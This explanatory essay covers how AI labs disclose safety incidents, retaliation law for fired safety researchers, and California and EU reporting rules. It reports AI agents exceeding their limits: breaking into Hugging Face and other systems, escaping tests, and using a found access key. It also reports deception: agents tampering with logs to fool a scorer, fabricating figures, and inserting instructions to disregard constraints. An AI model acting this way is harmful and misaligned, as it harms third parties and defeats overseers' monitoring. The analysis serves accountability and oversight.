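By his account, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets, and he showed it to a few colleagues and leaders. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. According to Zvi, he also said that human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

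The incident that led directly to his dismissal involved a different document, about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which was normal at OpenAI then. When he asked what was confidential, the company reportedly pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a four-year goal for solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

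His reply is good but not conclusive. A public research goal suggests when a company thinks AGI might arrive, while an internal planning date could reveal when the company expects to build it. Nobody can judge how much the line added unless they have read the document.

Aschenbrenner also says the company told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. If a company told an employee that today, the employee would have direct evidence of its motive, which is rare in these cases. The memo was about protecting secrets, and an employer that punishes someone for telling directors its security is poor will probably hear about fewer weaknesses.

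### Proving why someone was fired

The outcome of a retaliation case often depends on who has to prove what. Three legal tests are useful here.

The NLRB's test comes from *Wright Line* (1980). The Board's general counsel must first show that protected concerted activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal. This usually requires evidence that the employee took part in such activity and that the employer knew about it and was hostile to it. Suspicious timing or changes in the employer's explanation for the dismissal can help. The employer then wins if it proves that it would probably have fired the person anyway.

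OpenAI knew what the researchers thought, since they had posted about AI safety on X in September. The timing could suggest hostility, but it also fits a leak inquiry that began with an article on September 1. It is less clear whether the law protected what they did. Arguing with colleagues for safer models is concerted activity, but it may be too remote from working conditions to be protected. Wang's role in running a program could also make her a manager, which would exclude her from protection altogether.

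The second test is the Supreme Court's. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities at the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS soon fired him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Court unanimously held that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must prove that the report contributed to the firing but doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. (An appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025 over an error in the jury instructions.)

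Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of certain kinds of fraud, mainly at companies with publicly traded securities, and the published accounts don't suggest that the three reported any. But if a test like the one in *Murray* applied, they wouldn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was angry with them or wanted to silence them. It would be enough that a protected report played some part in the decision, even if the executives sincerely thought they were only protecting secrets.

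SB 53 sets the third test, which divides the burden of proof in the same way but protects different reports. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical wording in the state's general whistleblower law and held that the employee needn't prove the company's stated reason was a pretext.

The standard of proof can change the result. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI would have fired Balesni anyway because of his Signal chats. OpenAI would win under *Wright Line*, which requires it to show only that this is more likely than not, but lose under SB 53, which requires clear and convincing evidence, meaning that it must be highly probable.

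That advantage helps only someone who made a protected report. SB 53 doesn't protect talking to METR or Greenblatt. It could protect Balesni if he told directors or responsible managers that less visible reasoning created a catastrophic risk, or that the company was violating its own published safety framework. Korbak might have said something similar while studying the Astra models. Wang would need to have given a similar warning, and would then argue that OpenAI used the email as an excuse. OpenAI would have to show convincingly that it would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same mistake.

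The three could therefore be right about every disputed fact and still lose if OpenAI fired them only for outside conversations that no statute protects. OpenAI could also lose under SB 53, even with proof that someone broke a rule, if it had let others off for the same thing. Most of the evidence that would decide the matter is not public.

| Missing evidence | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The Signal messages | Whether they contained unpublished details of a model |
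| The policies in force before September, and Korbak's instructions for dealing with METR | Whether OpenAI had authorized the disclosures |
| The researchers' written warnings to managers and directors | Whether they made any protected report |
| Dated notes of the decision to fire them | Whether those warnings played a part |
| Penalties in earlier cases | Whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for the same conduct |

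The warnings and the notes matter most for a retaliation claim, while the messages matter most for the public's opinion of the three. The messages may no longer exist, which would make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one.

### Trust and fear

The researchers say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues argue that if people can now be fired for conduct that was normal last month, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

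So far this is a prediction by people with a grievance, and no published survey shows whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter. But it is plausible, because employees who don't know why a colleague was fired will tend to avoid everything that colleague was known for. OpenAI fired Korbak the same week its president signed the White House Accord, so staff could reasonably wonder how closely they were supposed to cooperate with outside evaluators.

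The company's side also deserves weight. OpenAI says it can't do its work without "a high degree of trust," and a lab that never fires safety staff for leaking has in effect exempted them from its rules. OpenAI also had practical reasons to worry, since it found a listening device in a conference room that same week. When a researcher discusses secrets in messages that delete themselves, her employer has to rely on her word about what she disclosed.

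In the invented example used earlier, a team has 50 people, and each person who notices a hidden danger has an even chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 39%. Suppose an unexplained firing halves each person's chance of speaking up and their yearly chance of leaking. The team's yearly leak risk falls from about 5% to 2.5%, but the chance that anyone reports the danger falls from 39% to 22%. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if the secret is a set of pathogen instructions, but it is very bad if the danger is an agent about to break into another company.

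A clear explanation should deter the forbidden conduct without scaring people away from permitted conduct that resembles it. A lab can publish the rule internally without naming anyone. For example, it could tell staff that sending unpublished model designs to an outsider through an unapproved app is a firing offense, that discussing published results with the same person is not, and that questions from an evaluator go to a designated colleague who will answer within a day.

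## Deciding what to tell the public

The lab in the invented leak could have avoided it by announcing the high score and the empty posts itself. A lab that has something the public may need to know can publish it now, publish it later, publish a redacted account, or tell only officials.

### Four choices

Publishing at once makes sense when people can act on the news. If an agent has copied a company's passwords, the company's customers need to know immediately, even if nobody yet understands how it happened. But early accounts contain mistakes. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and later added that its Astra model was not involved. Dubach considers such changes a failure only if they are made silently, so a lab should date each correction and leave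 the old wording visible.

Waiting to disclose is better when the danger is temporary, usually because someone is repairing a flaw. But the lab should set a disclosure date as soon as it decides to wait, since a delay without one easily becomes permanent.

Publishing a redacted version works well when a document mixes facts the public can use with details an attacker could use. It has a great advantage over saying nothing, because readers can see that something was removed and ask about it.

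Telling only officials is right for something like instructions for making a pathogen, where a government may be able to reduce the danger and no one else has a legitimate use for the details. But then the public can't check whether the officials did anything. Secrecy also doesn't last if outsiders can work out the information themselves, as the US government found when it tried to stop The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

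The hazard markings in the five-part memo mostly determine what the lab can tell the public. The lab should share the instructions with officials at most. It can publish everything else by the launch, though it probably won't want to.

Whatever it tells the public, the lab should first warn anyone it has harmed. A private warning doesn't help attackers, so the reasons for delaying publication rarely justify delaying the warning.

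### What California makes a lab publish

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, removes some of these choices. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. The framework must also cover incidents and the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on investigating and externally reporting incidents, and sets risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

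The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose the lab in the memo raised its limit from 50% to 65% after seeing the score of 61%. It would have to explain the change publicly, but under the statute's wording it could launch before doing so.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all this in the system card, the long document that labs usually publish with a new model.

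A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, in as much detail as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

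The redaction rule is sensible but easy to avoid. "Trade secrets" covers a lot of what a lab knows. More importantly, the law requires only summaries, and an author who leaves out a bad result has made no redaction to explain. The ban on misleading statements might apply to a serious omission, but someone would first have to know about it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From January 2027, the office will also publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the public will get much less detail because the report will combine the information and leave out names.

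The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers a theft of weights that hurts someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and, on the public evidence, caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The best argument for counting it as a reportable incident is that OpenAI's agents acted deceptively by tampering with the logs of their own actions, in a test meant to measure hacking rather than dishonesty. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company, and that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. If the breach was reportable,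 the report was due by August 4, 15 days after OpenAI found that its agents were responsible. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one, because incident reports are exempt from records requests.

### Europe's power to ask

California mostly leaves companies to decide whether they have something to report, but the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information. It has been able to do so since August 2, 2026, when its power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. A formal demand must state its purpose and set a deadline, and a company that replies with incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

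The office used the power within weeks. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

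*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether either company's agents had hit organizations based in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting this point in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies' argument fits the usual purpose of a research exemption, which is to leave alone work that hasn't reached the public, but it fits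 less well when the work involved breaking into someone else's servers.

Even a successful inquiry mainly informs officials. The AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets, so Europeans may learn that the Commission fined a company long before they learn exactly what the company did.

### Coordinated disclosure of security flaws

Software security has an established way to publish dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix.

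Notifying the maker privately protects users until the flaw is fixed. The deadline adds the threat of publication, because makers used to leave reports unaddressed for years when repairs cost money and nobody outside knew about the flaw.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software. OpenAI reports these flaws privately to the software's maker, and the policy makes disclosure "discreet by default" without committing to strict timelines. A security engineer checks each report before it goes out. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent, but it can publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maker can't be reached or has been slow to act. This flexibility helps a volunteer who maintains a popular program in the evenings, but makers can't be sure how long they have before OpenAI considers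 them slow. The policy also allows OpenAI to deviate from it.

The discovery of a weakness in HAWK shows disclosure working well. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces that work to its square root. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

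Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication exposed no users, and the fix was not to adopt it. Deciding what to publish is harder when millions of people already run the flawed software, particularly if an AI model finds thousands of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The true share may be higher, since maintainers don't always announce repairs, and some reports were probably recent.

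A fixed deadline works badly at that scale. Suppose all 4,866 reports went out on one day and maintainers could repair 100 flaws a week. After 90 days they would have repaired about 1,300. A lab that kept strictly to its deadline would then publish roughly 3,600 unrepaired flaws, along with instructions for exploiting them.

Dropping the deadline would be unsafe, because a criminal with a similar model can find the same flaws without reading a ledger. The lab can do more to speed up repairs by paying for help at small projects and by sending a tested fix with each report, starting with the most damaging flaws. Meanwhile, it can publish how many flaws remain unfixed and for how long, as a ledger does, which puts some pressure on maintainers without helping attackers much. If the backlog still grows, the lab should extend the deadline for less serious flaws and say publicly that it has done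 so.

### How OpenAI disclosed its incidents

Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws in other people's software, so it gives little guidance to a lab whose own agents have attacked someone. OpenAI was in this position for much of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The agent's developer was OpenAI | OpenAI |
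| August 26 | Missed warning signs, and access to other outside systems | OpenAI |
| Early September | Agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki | Independent researchers |
| September 16 | Six cases of misbehavior in training and testing | OpenAI |
| September 29 | Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring | The New York Times |
| About October 1 | OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to agent activity | OpenAI |

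OpenAI's defense of its conduct in July is that it didn't know its own agents were involved. Its technical report dates the height of the attack to between July 11 and 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert went off on July 19, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20 and disclosed it publicly on July 21. Others reported a ten-day delay, which makes sense only if the count starts during the attack.

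If that account is right, the failure in July was mostly one of monitoring, and taking a day to disclose it was reasonable. Still, the late detection affected Hugging Face, which had by then reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

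OpenAI's silence about the wiki is harder to excuse. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI reportedly knew about the wiki for months and disclosed nothing until outsiders found it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that it had known for weeks, but either would have been long enough to write to a website's owner.

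OpenAI's explanation was that the industry lacked rules. In a post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards," and it said it was working with dozens of regulators on the matter. The explanation has some merit. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but as Constantin points out, a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly count as either.

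Nolan replies that OpenAI should "absolutely" have disclosed some of the hacks sooner. She also argues that each lab still has sole control over how much outsiders hear when something goes wrong. The lack of a standard explains why a company isn't sure what to publish, but not why the company told nobody. The wiki was worth reporting even though the damage was slight, because it was evidence that agents were using other people's websites without permission.

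On September 16, OpenAI published the standard it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes which cases the company will report, how it decides, and what each report will contain. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also gave staff a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

The six cases OpenAI released that day disclose more than a cautious lawyer would have advised. In one, a model looking for earnings figures found somebody's exposed access key in public code, used it, still couldn't find the figures, and made them up. In another, a model in training added instructions to its own summaries, including some to disregard its constraints (Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*). Outsiders would probably never have discovered either case. OpenAI argued that decisions about AI need "evidence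 that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves."

But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still picks the cases. All six involved unreleased models or training runs and embarrassed only OpenAI. Sam Altman said in October that more disclosures would follow, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Nobody outside OpenAI can check that yet. It would help if OpenAI published how many cases it had reviewed and decided not to report, with a one-line reason for each.

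Officials aren't relying on the framework either. Around October 1, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What investors get to read

Investors sometimes learn safety information before anyone else. On November 10, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its SEC filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up, so an expectation alone would be enough.

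METR's redacted assessment may have prompted the amendment, but the law gives a company a separate reason to be frank when it sells shares. Buyers can sue if the filing for the sale contains an important falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company rarely faces that kind of liability for a blog post about safety.

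Securities law is an unreliable way to learn about danger, though. Its test is whether a fact would matter to someone buying shares. A crossed threshold may well qualify, since it can bring new costs and restrictions, but a model that gives slightly better help to poisoners may not. Companies that stay private don't file at all. The amendment gave Anthropic's conclusion without the evidence, so readers know that the company thinks it crossed its own threshold but can't judge whether it should have concluded this earlier.

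### A publication template

A lab can avoid arguing about the form of each disclosure by settling it in advance. The example below is invented.

| Heading | What the lab might write |
|---|---|
| What happened | On April 2, during a test, one of our agents left its test environment and logged in to a supplier's servers with a password it had found. It had access for 19 hours. A member of staff noticed on April 3. Our chief executive knew that evening. |
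| Who was affected | One supplier, which we told on April 3. We have found no sign that the agent read customer data, but the logs for three of the 19 hours are missing. |
| How serious it was | The agent copied 212 files and changed none. A person who did this would probably have committed a crime. |
| What changed | Test environments no longer have internet access. People who did not build them will try to break out of them by April 20. |
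| What is withheld | Two paragraphs on how the agent got out, and the supplier's name. |
| Why | The same way out may work at other labs, which we have warned. The supplier asked us not to name it. |
| When we will review this | June 1, or when the other labs have made repairs, if that is sooner. We will then publish the two paragraphs or explain why not. |

A company will most want to omit the date on which its chief executive found out. That date is also one of the most useful entries, because it lets readers distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure, which was the main question about OpenAI in both July and September. The notice should also mention the missing logs, because "We have found no sign" means very little if the lab couldn't check.

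The lab should be able to fill in a first version within a day or two, writing "not yet known" where necessary. It should decide beforehand who will sign it, and that person shouldn't be the manager who ran the test.

### Telling a security redaction from a reputational one

Readers of a redacted document can use the location of the gaps to judge why material was removed. An attacker wants methods, passwords and the locations of weak points. The date of a meeting, the name of the executive who approved a launch, or the number of earlier warnings is of no use to him. If the gaps mostly cover details like these, security is probably not the reason.

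Readers can next check the reason given for a redaction. An expert can judge whether the harm is plausible if the company writes "Removed because readers could use it against models now on sale," but not if it writes only "Removed for confidentiality reasons." Security redactions also tend to be temporary, since most flaws get repaired, so a company that never restores anything invites suspicion.

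It helps to compare what a company has told different people. Forlini notes that OpenAI's August report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference. Security can't explain leaving out messages an audience had already seen, though the reason may be as innocent as length. Security might explain leaving out the prompt, since a prompt that sets agents hacking could conceivably help someone. But the test came with standard templates, and OpenAI didn't respond when Forlini asked about the prompt.

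Hugging Face's own account, published four weeks earlier, included lines of code. An attacker's developer needs a fairly specific reason to publish less detail than the victim has already judged safe.

None of this works on a redaction that both protects security and hides a lab's failure. For example, a paragraph explaining how an agent escaped may also reveal that an engineer had reported the vulnerability before the escape. The lab should then remove the description of the method and keep the sentence about the engineer. If it removes both, readers can't tell that the redaction also hides the engineer's report, so someone cleared to read the full text has to check.
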